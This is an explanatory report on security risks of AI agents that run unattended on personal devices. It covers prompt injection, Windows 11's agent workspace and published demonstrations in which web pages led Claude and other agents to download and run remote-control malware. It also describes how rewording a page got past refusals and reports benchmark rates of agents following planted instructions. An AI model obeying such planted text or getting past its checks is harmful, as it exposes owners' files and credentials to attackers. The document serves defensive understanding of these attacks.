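# Security risks of AI agents that run in the background on personal computers and phones

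## What background agents are and how they change a device's security

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A background agent does this on a computer or phone without the owner watching each step. It may sort mail, fill in a spreadsheet or install software needed for a task while the owner does something else or sleeps. Programmers already had such tools in 2025, but OpenClaw, a free agent Peter Steinberger released that November, brought the idea to a wider public. People installed it on Mac minis and even old Android phones and sent it orders over WhatsApp or Telegram, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a user's account of the agent's first year. Google, Perplexity, Nvidia, Xiaomi, LG, Meta and OpenAI have since released their own personal agents.

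A background agent is useful only if it can reach the owner's files, accounts and programs, and that access creates two dangers. The agent can bring malware onto the device. It also gives attackers and other software new ways to get into the device, because influencing the agent gives them some of its access.

### How many people use them

Most public figures on the use of these agents come from their makers, and they measure different things. The OpenClaw project claimed more than three million users in April 2026, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's code repository had passed 360,000 stars on GitHub by May, though a star is more like a bookmark than an installation. In June, OpenAI reported more than five million weekly users of Codex, which began as a coding agent. About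 a fifth were office and other knowledge workers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

Growth since then looks fast. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said its Harness agent had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November 2026, up from about 271,000 at the end of September, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*. That figure covers people who connect to DeepSeek's own servers, so it does not equal the number of desktop installations, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *DeepSeek Harness arriva a 1,54 milioni di utenti attivi al giorno* (2026). The same article cites a count by the research firm QuestMobile of 32.4 million monthly users in September for WorkBuddy, an office assistant from Tencent.

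OpenAI's always-on agents, which it calls dots, reached the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan in December. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, but not how many use dots. Each dot does its web tasks on a cloud computer. This moves some of the risk off the owner's device, but the agent can still reach the mail and calendar accounts that the owner connects. The number of people who let an agent run unattended on their own machine remains uncertain, because none of these figures counts them separately.

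### The agent loop

Pirch and colleagues use the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program that the agent can call with set arguments, such as to write a file, search the web, send an email or run a command. The language model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the runtime, turns some of that text into actions on the device.

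The loop begins when the runtime assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, any stored notes about the user, the conversation so far and the new request. The model processes this text and returns either an answer or a structured request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool, the runtime executes the call on the device, adds the output to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt. This continues until the model returns an answer with no tool call or the runtime reaches a limit.

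*How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude agents, gives the example of a user asking an agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. The user's one-sentence request leads to five actions that the user didn't individually choose, and larger jobs involve dozens.

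Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a set of equations, two of which matter for security:

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

Here O is what the agent observes at step t, M its memory, Z its plan, E the feedback from its last action and A the action it takes. Neither equation has a variable for who wrote the observation. Each memory builds on the one before, and each action depends on the current memory, so a web page the agent reads at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 30.

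### What running in the background adds

Unlike a chatbot, which waits for someone to type, a background agent has a runtime that waits for events. Pirch and colleagues list incoming messages, timers and webhooks (requests that another online service sends automatically) among these events. In OpenClaw, events arrive at the gateway, an always-running local service that connects the model, the tools and the user's messaging accounts. On Linux and macOS, the operating system runs this gateway as a system service, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*.

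OpenClaw's setup procedure creates a job named "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a default time limit of 48 hours for a single run. In Hermes, another open-source agent, a timer inserts a stored prompt into an idle conversation as an ordinary user message, as Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains. The model therefore receives a prompt that the owner wrote a month ago and has forgotten in the same form as one the owner has just typed.

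An agent that runs unattended also needs long-lasting credentials stored where it can read them, because it cannot ask its owner for a password when it checks mail at three in the morning. Pirch and colleagues list keys for the model service, credentials for user accounts and local files among the things an OpenClaw agent requires. OpenClaw's *Security* includes a chapter on which files on the disk hold credentials.

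The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined store their memory in text files of long-term lessons and daily notes, and they condense older material when the prompt grows too long. Text that an attacker planted can survive the condensing and influence runs weeks later. An optional feature that OpenClaw documented in July 2026 infers follow-up tasks from normal conversation and checks in about them later, so a passing remark may lead to a future task.

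Background agents can act while nobody is watching. A scheduled OpenClaw check that finds nothing can end without sending a message, and how much of a run's transcript the user sees depends on the messaging channel and the settings. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer require approval before a tool runs, but someone has to be there to give it. OpenClaw stops the run's clock while an approval request is pending. Owners who want the work done by morning therefore have a reason to approve actions in advance.

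OpenClaw's defaults offer some protection. On a regular installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. These defaults limit who can give the agent instructions, but they do not screen the web pages and emails it reads while following those instructions.

### What protects a device today

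DOS and the early versions of Windows had one kind of user, who could do anything. Current systems separate accounts from one another and ask for a password or confirmation before a program gets administrator rights. But a program that someone starts on a desktop computer normally inherits the user's authority, so it can read, change or run anything that the user's account can. A text editor, for example, can open the user's tax return even though nobody specifically gave it permission to.

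Phones restrict apps more tightly than personal computers do. An Android or iOS app requests access to functions such as the camera or the contacts, and the user grants or refuses it. On both kinds of device, the operating system also gives each running program its own memory, so that one cannot read another's. Malware scanners look for harmful code among the files and programs that get past these barriers.

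Device security rests on the assumption that a program, unless it is malware, acts for the person who started it. A background agent can stop acting for its owner even though it is legitimate software. An attacker with limited access to a computer often has to find another flaw to gain more rights, a step called privilege escalation. An attacker who can steer an agent may not need this step, because the owner has already given the agent those rights.

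App permissions also help less, because they apply to one app at a time. Pirch and colleagues argue that a weather add-on should not have access to private email, yet inside an agent the weather and mail tools feed the same prompt. They tested four agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data this way. All four also enforce file access limits at the same privilege level at which they process incoming text. In an operating system, the kernel (the protected core) enforces such limits at a higher privilege level, where ordinary programs cannot change them.

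Malware scanners may miss an attack on an agent because the harmful part can be a paragraph of English. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an opinion piece by an employee of a security-services firm, argues that conventional controls have trouble recognising harmful logic in that form. The piece contains no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because a polite request to email a folder to someone contains no malicious code. If the agent then downloads a malicious program, the scanner has its usual chance to catch it.

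### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security researchers have long called a program a "confused deputy" if someone tricks it into using its authority for a person who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

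Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and those of the user who ran it, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and could do so only for a file they had the right to use.

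That remedy works because a programmer can keep the two purposes apart, with one part of the compiler writing statistics and another writing debugging output. An agent decides what to do from a single body of text that its owner and any number of strangers may have written. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

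David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruitment system in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The operator instructs a model to score applicants' CVs, but one applicant hides a line of text in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview, and the model may well follow it.

The essay draws a comparison with SQL injection, in which a database runs a value typed into a web form as a command. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database engine never interprets the value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the owner's request and the stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can make the model less likely to follow planted text by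 labeling the untrusted part or training the model to give it less weight. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that such methods will ever eliminate the risk.

This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't include a failure rate, but it explains why he wants fixed limits on what the system can do, enforced outside the model. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as a wholly untrusted component. One simple rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to limit a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is handling. While reading a stranger's email, a background agent could then do no more than the stranger could. That would rule out much of what people install it for, such as adding a meeting proposed in the email to their calendar.

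### Three routes to the device

An attacker can steer the agent with hostile content, get a hostile add-on installed in it, or use its interfaces, credentials or permissions from outside. Attacks often combine these routes. For example, content on a hostile web page may lead an agent to install a hostile add-on. However, the attacker has to get past different defenses on each route.

An attacker can target an agent by putting hostile content anywhere the agent will look. For example, an owner might ask for a price comparison of washing machines, and one shop's page might contain invisible instructions for any agent to download a "price checker" and run it. If the agent complies, the owner has malware without having clicked on anything. Microsoft warned about this outcome when it brought agents into Windows 11. Unit 42, the research division of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported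 in March 2026 that it had found hidden instructions for agents on websites, according to Malay Mail. One was an instruction for any agent that read it to delete its database. The report describes attempts but no confirmed victims.

Owners can compromise their own devices by installing a hostile add-on. For example, someone who wants help with invoices might install a free skill, which is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The skill might also include an instruction to copy the browser's saved passwords to a stranger's server. Pirch and colleagues put the number of available skills at over a million, and they cite the malware-analysis service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Skills are harder to inspect than ordinary software because they describe how to reach a goal and leave the model to decide during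 the run which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it runs.

An outside attacker can exploit an agent without fooling its model. Malware hidden in a free game, for example, can use an agent already on the laptop to find documents instead of searching the disk itself, and the agent also holds the mail login. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks told AFP that intruders inside an organisation's systems now go "immediately" to its internal AI agent and use it to look for more information. Attackers can also work remotely. Xataka reports that 42,000 OpenClaw installations were at one point exposed to the internet, and that a flaw let an attacker take control of a personal installation with a single click. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not have fixed either problem. The ordinary software around the model has to check who is connecting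 and what they may ask for.

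## Windows 11's agent workspace and Microsoft's malware warning

On 16 October 2025 Microsoft announced that Copilot, its AI assistant, would soon work directly on the files of a Windows 11 computer. The company had announced a web version of the feature, Copilot Actions, in May, for jobs such as booking a table or ordering groceries. The PC version would sort holiday photos or pull information out of a PDF, according to Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025). The agent operates programs by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling. Windows gives it a separate desktop, called the agent workspace, so that the owner can keep working.

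Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), published the same day, warns that "cross-prompt injection", the company's term for prompt injection, can cause "unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation". Exfiltration means copying data out to an attacker. The feature's support page, Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), gives the same warning and advises users to understand the security implications before enabling an agent.

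The press began covering the warning a month later. On 17 November Microsoft began offering Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, though not in the European Economic Area. Windows Central described the support page as a day old, although Microsoft's note dates the first version to October. BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users* said in its headline that "This AI Feature Can Install Viruses". Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agents Malware* (2025) asked why Microsoft was going ahead if it thought agents risky enough to need separate accounts, isolated sessions and tamper-evident logs.

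BGR's headline is wrong about which component creates the malware risk. The risk comes from the AI agent. The new Windows setting contains no AI and creates the account and workspace meant to confine the agent. An agent installed without such confinement poses the same risk with the user's full authority. Windows Latest's question is better, but software that needs isolation can still be fit for use. Web browsers, for example, isolate the pages they load. It matters more whether the workspace's isolation stops the two harms Microsoft named.

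### How the workspace limits an agent

The setting, "Experimental agentic features", is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to every user of the computer. A parent who enables it for her own use also enables it for her children's accounts. The children would still have to start an agent themselves, but they aren't asked about the setting.

Once the setting is on, Windows can create a separate standard account for the agent, without administrator rights. Each file and folder has an access control list that specifies which accounts may use it and how. When the agent tries to open a file or folder, Windows checks the list for the agent's account instead of the user's, so the agent doesn't inherit the user's permissions the way a program normally would. Windows makes this check outside the model, so a hostile document can't change the result even if it persuades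 the model.

The agent's account also has its own Windows session, as if a second person had logged in to the same machine. Testers who tried to shut down the PC during a Copilot Actions task might see a warning that someone else was still using it. The session limits what the agent can see of the owner's desktop. Microsoft chose it over a full virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, because a session uses fewer resources. The company also promised to defend the workspace under its usual security-servicing criteria, which determine which flaws get a security fix.

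The agent has its own account, so to let it work on the owner's files, Windows gives it read and write access to six of the owner's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the November preview, turning on the setting granted this access, and the owner could withdraw it only by turning the whole setting off. The agent can also open any folder that every signed-in user can open, such as the public folders Windows provides for sharing between accounts.

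In December 2025 Microsoft added a permission setting for each agent. By default, Windows now asks for consent when an agent requests access to the six folders, and the owner can always allow access, have Windows ask every time, or never allow it. Microsoft's support page describes this as one decision about all six folders, so someone who only wants an agent to tidy Downloads would apparently have to give it access to Documents as well. Copilot lets users attach a particular file or folder to a task, but the support page doesn't describe this as a limit on what the agent can access.

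The agent can use any program installed for all users of the computer. An owner can limit this by installing programs only for particular users. Programs that the agent uses run in its own account. Judging by the file rules, they probably start without the owner's saved logins, which browsers and mail programs usually keep in parts of the user's profile outside the six folders. This would not apply to any service that the owner signs in to inside the agent's session.

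Agents can also use MCP servers, which Microsoft calls agent connectors. These programs offer tools or data to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. If a connector ran in the owner's account, the contained agent could use it to get files that the agent itself may not open, a problem known as the confused deputy. Since the December builds, Windows has run registered connectors inside the workspace by default and asked the owner for permission before an agent uses them.

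A proxy handles the traffic between programs and connectors and applies the consent and logging rules, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). By default, Windows offers agents only connectors that are validly signed, declare the capabilities they need and can run in containment. Developers can relax these checks for testing if they put the machine in developer mode. An owner who follows a hobbyist's instructions to switch that mode on could lose this protection without realising it.

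### A hostile document in Downloads

Suppose an owner asks Copilot to sort her Downloads folder by subject and allows access to the six folders. One file is a PDF that a stranger emailed her as an invoice. It contains hidden instructions for any agent that reads it to download a program, run it and leave a copy on the desktop. The agent opens the PDF to determine its subject, and the model follows the instructions. What happens next is inferred from the access rules Microsoft has documented, assuming that Windows enforces them without a flaw.

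The program runs in the agent's separate account with the agent's rights, so it can't open the owner's browser data or make changes that need an administrator, such as installing a driver. This would defeat the usual method of an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords, browser sessions and keys and sends them to an attacker. The browser profile in the agent's account would have little or nothing in it. The program also can't add itself to the list of programs that start when the owner logs in, because that list belongs to her account. If she had run the same file herself, it could have done all of this except make the changes that need an administrator.

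But the agent can still access the six folders, where many people keep their most important files. It can read a tax return or a passport scan in Documents, and it can probably upload them too, since Microsoft's documentation of the workspace describes limits on file access but not on which websites an agent may contact. This theft requires no malware. The agent can also change or delete any files it has write access to. Ransomware running in the agent's account could encrypt family photos without administrator rights. If the agent were instructed to change the bank details in an invoice template, the change would be harder to notice.

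The copy on the desktop creates a different problem. The agent has given it a harmless name, perhaps that of a summary of the finished job. The owner comes back, sees the file she expected and double-clicks it. Because she started the program, Windows runs it in her account rather than the agent's, and it can reach her saved passwords. The agent never exceeded its rights, since it only put a file in a folder where it had permission to write.

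The Downloads folder may be an even better place than the desktop to plant a malicious program. People expect to find installers there, and an agent tidying the folder has a legitimate reason to rename and replace files. A hijacked agent could replace an installer with a malicious program of the same name. The malware scanner might still catch either file, but the account boundary offers no further protection. Microsoft's promise to defend the workspace probably wouldn't cover this either, because nothing has broken out of the workspace.

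Planted files can spread beyond one desktop. The agent's access still applies to folders that the owner has moved elsewhere on the file system. If one of these folders synchronises with a cloud service, a file planted there will also appear on the owner's other devices. On a shared PC, the agent could leave a file in a public folder for someone else in the household to open. Choosing "never allow" would not prevent that, because the setting covers only the six personal folders.

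Read-only access would keep the agent from putting malware in the personal folders, but it would also keep the agent from tidying them. Windows could instead let the agent work on copies and show the owner a list of changes before applying them, though the owner would still have to spot one malicious file among perhaps two hundred.

### Microsoft's principles and the preview

Microsoft set out three goals for agents in Windows. An agent's actions should be observable and distinguishable from the user's, agents should protect the data they handle, and users should approve every action and every request for data. The support page adds more detailed principles, including least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The preview met some of these standards much better than others.

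It did best at telling agents and users apart. Work done in the workspace runs under the agent's account, and administrators can follow it with the usual Windows account and event log tools. Microsoft also wants a "tamper-evident" log, which would show any later changes. But it says only that Windows "should" be able to check this, and the support page doesn't tell home users how to find or read such a log. Attribution would also fail in the Downloads example when it mattered most, because a log would show that the agent created the planted file but that the owner ran it.

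The preview follows the principle of least privilege less closely. The agent has no administrator rights, as the principle requires. But Microsoft also wrote that privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and read and write access to six folders is more than a task involving one folder needs. The "Ask every time" setting comes closest to a time limit, since "Allow always" lasts until the owner changes it. The October post had promised that an agent would have "no ability to make changes to your device without your intervention". In the November preview, that intervention could be a single click an administrator had made weeks earlier to give access to the six folders.

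The gap between Microsoft's stated goals and its commitments is widest on user approval. The goal is for users to approve every action, but Microsoft's October post says only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps. Windows itself displays the prompt for folder access, so an agent cannot skip it. For sensitive steps, the wording suggests that the agent itself asks for approval. If the model decides when to ask, hidden text that controls the model can tell it not to. Users can watch the agent and take over at any time, but a background agent is useful because they don't have to watch it. Prompts for every click would probably not help much, since people who see dozens of them tend to approve without reading.

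Microsoft's October principles also require agents that integrate with Windows to be signed by a trusted source, so that Windows can block malicious ones. Signing does not stop the hostile PDF, which misuses a genuine, correctly signed agent.

These rules applied to an unfinished product, and Microsoft said from the beginning that it would add finer controls before a general release. The December consent choices were an improvement because, even with the setting on, the owner had to decide whether agents could access her files.

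### Copilot's local actions

The general release has been slow. In January 2026, Microsoft was urging developers to build agents for the workspace, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is encouraging developers to build next-gen AI agents for Windows 11* (2026). In November, a year after the preview began, Clubic's *Windows 11 : Copilot va bientôt pouvoir faire le ménage* (2026) still described Copilot Actions as available to some Insiders outside the European Economic Area, so most Windows users have never had the feature that prompted the alarm.

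On 7 October 2026, Microsoft announced something broader, "Hybrid Intelligence", which adds three capabilities to Copilot. "Local context" lets the assistant consult files and recent activity on the PC, "local actions" lets it make changes there, and "local models" run on the PC instead of in a data center. Each has its own switch, according to Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026).

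Beyond sorting files, Microsoft wants Copilot to examine the PC's diagnostics, help with troubleshooting and run code, according to Clubic's *Microsoft mise sur l'intelligence hybride pour rendre Copilot moins dépendant du cloud*. Jacob Andreou, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, said it would be able to control and change whatever he can as a user, though always with permission, according to Computertrends' *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*. Taken literally, this would give Copilot the user's authority, which the 2025 agent account was meant to withhold. However, Andreou's description of what Copilot can do did not specify which account it runs in.

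His recorded demonstration used Autopilot, a Microsoft agent that can work continuously in the background and was then in private testing. Mynavi News' *Microsoft Copilot+ PCの新機能、エージェントタスクをローカル処理* (2026) reports that Autopilot found an accountant's email asking for tax papers, listed the requested documents, and gathered them from Downloads, Documents and Pictures. It then renamed and compressed the files and drafted a reply, all in about a minute and without using the cloud. It waited for approval before sending the reply.

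Running the model locally keeps the tax papers off Microsoft's servers, but it doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a local model reads the same hostile text. An attacker might only need to pose as the accountant. If the email in the demonstration had come from an impostor, the agent could have put the owner's tax papers in a reply without breaking any rule, and her review of the draft would have been the last chance to stop it.

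Microsoft showed more of the permissions in November 2026 at Ignite, its conference for IT professionals. A user asked Copilot to move analyst reports from Downloads to a folder in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, to share with colleagues. Copilot moved eight PDFs, none of which had "analyst report" in its name, so it had to read their contents. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot potrà spostare e rinominare i file del PC con un comando* (2026) reports that Copilot first asked for two permissions, one to access and change files on the PC and one for the folder. The user could postpone the decision or allow access for that session. There was no option to allow access permanently, which is stricter than the 2025 preview, where users could choose "allow always".

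Each file move had an undo button beside it, which would help with a misfiled report but can't retrieve a document that has already left the computer. Sources differ on what the user's consent covers. ITHome's *拯救爆满的“下载”文件夹* (2026), relaying a report by Windows Latest, describes access limited to the current conversation and the relevant folders. TecnoAndroid notes that Microsoft has not specified whether consent covers one folder, a whole drive or the task.

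It is also unclear whether local actions will run in the agent workspace. *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot* (2026) describes them as building on the Copilot Actions preview, but Clubic's November article points out that Microsoft has not explained how the isolated environment and the folder permissions will apply. TecnoAndroid has also found no link so far to Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), the separate containment layer for agents that Microsoft made generally available in October. If local actions run under a separate agent account, the protections in the Downloads example still apply, but so does the risk from the planted file. If they run in the owner's account, a hijacked Copilot could reach her saved passwords, and the permission prompts would have to provide the protection that the account boundary provides in the preview.

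Microsoft has given no release date beyond "the coming months". Local actions will come to Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of these PCs a year, according to Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows business. Some owners will leave the feature off. Engadget's *Everything announced at Microsoft's Windows and Surface event* includes its writer's plan to turn it off as soon as possible, and mentions the backlash against Recall, an earlier Windows feature that records what is on the user's screen.

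## Agents tricked into downloading and running malware

A security researcher made an agent install malware a year before Microsoft warned that agents could do so. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Computer Use, which let its Claude model operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking, typing and running commands. Within days, Johann Rehberger used a web page to get Claude to install a program that gave him remote control of the computer. He called the result a "ZombAI", after "zombie", the usual word for a computer that an attacker controls remotely.

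### The 2024 demonstration

*ZombAIs*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the test. Rehberger set up a control server with Sliver, a tool that security testers use to imitate attackers, and built a Linux program that would connect to that server. He then put the program on a web server and had Claude visit a page he had written.

In his first attempts, Rehberger instructed Claude to download the program with a typed command. Claude objected that the address was untrusted and the action potentially dangerous. Rehberger then tried an approach that works on people, a new page with a single sentence asking the computer to download a "Support Tool" from a link and launch it. Claude clicked the link in Firefox. When it couldn't find the file where it expected, it searched the disk, gave the file permission to run and started it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, which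 let him run commands on the machine.

Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work". It could be so simple because Claude worked out, without instructions from the page, how to find a missing file and make it executable.

Rehberger doesn't report how many times he ran the test, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how likely it was to succeed. The attack also worked on software other than Claude's. In 2025 he used the same text to get OpenHands, an open-source agent, to download and run malware, according to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*.

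The attack took six steps, and a suitable control could have stopped it at any of them:

1. **Read.** The agent opened the hostile page. A list of permitted sites would have kept it away, but strangers can post comments and bug reports on sites that most lists would permit.
2. **Believe.** The model treated the sentence on the page as a request from its user. Training and filters make this less likely without ruling it out.
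3. **Download.** Firefox saved the program. A ban on downloading programs would have prevented this, but it would also rule out agents that install software for their owners.
4. **Make executable.** On Linux and macOS, a program file downloaded on its own usually needs permission to run, and Claude granted it. An approval prompt could have interrupted the attack here if someone had been there to read it. Windows has no equivalent step.
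5. **Run.** Antivirus software that recognised the file could have blocked it, as could a rule that only approved programs may start.
6. **Connect out.** A firewall that let the machine contact only known servers would have kept Rehberger from controlling it. Malware that deletes or encrypts files could still have done its damage.

Only the second step depends entirely on the model's judgment, which was inconsistent. Claude refused to fetch the program with a command but accepted it from a link labelled "Support Tool".

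### ClickFix, a trick for people that also works on agents

Rehberger's next demonstration adapted ClickFix, a scam that criminals were already using on people. In this scam, a web page claims that something is broken, or that visitors must prove they are human, and tells them to paste and run a command on their own computer. The command downloads and starts the malware. Victims usually reach the page through phishing emails, malicious advertisements or compromised websites, according to Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025).

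Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* describes a version for agents that Rehberger presented in May 2025. His page had a button that secretly copied a command to the clipboard. The page then showed instructions for opening a terminal (a window for typed commands), pasting the text and pressing Enter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the 2024 test, followed the instructions.

Claude sometimes refused when the page asked "Are you a Human?" Rehberger suspected that the question made the page look like a CAPTCHA, a test to keep out bots, which Anthropic had trained the model to leave to a person. When he changed the question to "Are you a Computer?" and relabelled the button, the refusals almost disappeared. If he was right about the cause, the page's appearance had triggered the safeguard, not the danger of running a stranger's command. Rehberger again gives no number of trials, saying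 only that refusals were rare and that nearly all his variations worked.

The security company Guardio built a related attack called "PromptFix", which puts the instructions in an invisible text box, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“PromptFix” Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats*. Someone watching the agent's screen would see an ordinary page.

Agents may be easier targets than people in one respect, because an attacker can practise without alerting the victim. The attacker can pay for access to the model the victim's agent uses and revise a malicious web page until the model downloads and runs the malware. If millions of agents use that model, the same page may work on many of them.

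### How operating systems check downloads

Windows and macOS try to warn people before they run a program from the internet, and both rely heavily on a label attached to the file. On Windows, the browser or mail program that saves the file adds a hidden label called the Mark of the Web, which records where the file came from. When someone opens a labelled program from the desktop or a folder, the SmartScreen component checks the program's reputation with Microsoft. If the program is unknown, SmartScreen shows a warning, which the user can normally click past.

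The label on macOS is called quarantine. The first time someone opens a quarantined program, a component called Gatekeeper checks whether an identified developer signed it and whether Apple has scanned it for malware. If the program passes, macOS asks the user to confirm before opening it. If it fails, macOS blocks it, but the user can usually override the block in the system settings.

On Windows and macOS, the common command-line download tools don't label files as coming from the internet, so SmartScreen and Gatekeeper normally skip these programs and no warning appears. Many agents tend to use the command line anyway, so an attacker doesn't have to make them do it. Suppose an owner asks her agent for a free PDF editor, and the agent finds an infected copy on an imitation of the developer's site. If the agent downloads it with a command, she sees no warning, whereas Windows might well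 have warned her about an unknown program if she had used her browser.

A file can also lose its label after the download. If a program arrives in a ZIP archive, the unpacking software has to copy the label from the archive to the program, and not all unpacking software does. Checks on which programs may start have little effect on scripts. To run a Python script, the computer starts the Python interpreter, a legitimate program that is already installed, and the interpreter reads the attacker's script as an ordinary file.

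Antivirus software can check files even when they have no label and nobody is there to read a warning. Microsoft Defender scans files as programs save or open them, and XProtect on macOS checks for known malware when a program first starts. Both still work when an agent uses the command line. They can miss new malware, which an attacker can test against the scanners before releasing it. UC Riverside's *Beware ClickFix Cybersecurity Attacks* (2026) warns that commands run in a terminal let malicious scripts get past browser and endpoint protections. This is true of the label-based checks but not always of antivirus software.

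Windows 11 also has a stricter check, Smart App Control, which can block an unknown, unsigned program without offering the user a way to run it. It can check programs that have no label, but it is turned off on many PCs.

A file that an agent downloads through an ordinary browser does get labelled as coming from the internet. In the 2024 demonstration, a Windows PC would probably have shown a SmartScreen warning before running the "Support Tool". But an agent that can click a link can also click "Run anyway", and the attacker could use the hostile page to tell it to expect the warning. Rehberger ran both demonstrations on Linux, so they don't show how Claude would have responded to one. Windows already displays requests for administrator rights on a separate screen where ordinary programs can't click. Showing download warnings there too would ensure that a person answered them, but the agent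 would have to wait for the answer.

### How often planted instructions work

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow planted instructions during long jobs. They wrote 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. Each task ran in a container (an isolated environment), where the agent could run one command per turn, typically for up to 30 turns. The researchers also wrote 56 attacks and planted them in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. One attack was an instruction to download and run an unknown program. Others were instructions to install a poisoned software package or to schedule a job that would run an attacker's script every minute.

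The team tested 19 models in 26,220 attacked runs without added defenses. On average, the attack influenced the agent's actions in 19.6% of a model's runs, according to another model that judged the records. An automatic check found physical evidence of the attack, such as changed credentials, in an average of 15.4% of runs. Much of the difference came from agents that started to comply but didn't produce the result the attacker wanted.

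These figures average over very different attacks, from lowering a version number to running an unknown program, so neither is the probability of a malware infection. The first figure may also be too low, because the judge missed some runs in which the agent complied. When people labelled a sample of 219 runs, they found that the agent complied in 60, of which the judge had missed 24. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, however, so the judge's error rate over all the runs was probably lower.

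Newer models did not always do better. The attacks influenced GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent small model, had the highest rate, 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating that result as evidence of resistance.

GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary part of the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so an owner who checked only the finished work would usually have found nothing wrong. Failed attacks may also go unnoticed, because no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs.

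Attack success varied widely by task, from 4.6% of runs on image processing to 49.9% on organising files and 51.6% on technical writing. The file-organising task is close to the job Microsoft chose for Copilot, although the agent in INFUSE worked through typed commands. Models that took more turns on average followed planted instructions more often, but any one model was no more likely to follow them in longer runs than in shorter ones.

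The software around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. Most of the tests used Mini-SWE-Agent, a very simple agent program. The researchers then repeated 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of this drop may be chance, since an attack that succeeds once won't always succeed again, even in the same program. But the commercial products probably prevented some of the attacks.

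INFUSE may understate real-world risk for two reasons. Its attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep revising one until it works. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested. The agents in INFUSE also worked only with text, so the benchmark doesn't cover tricks like ClickFix that rely on buttons and windows.

Two other tests cover agents that operate a graphical desktop. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combines websites with an operating system in one controlled environment, so that an instruction on a web page can lead to harm on the computer, as in the 2024 demonstration. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) focuses on instructions that the agent sees on the screen. Deleting hidden text from a page's code does not protect an agent from a visible pop-up, and an agent that works only from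 screenshots won't read the hidden text anyway.

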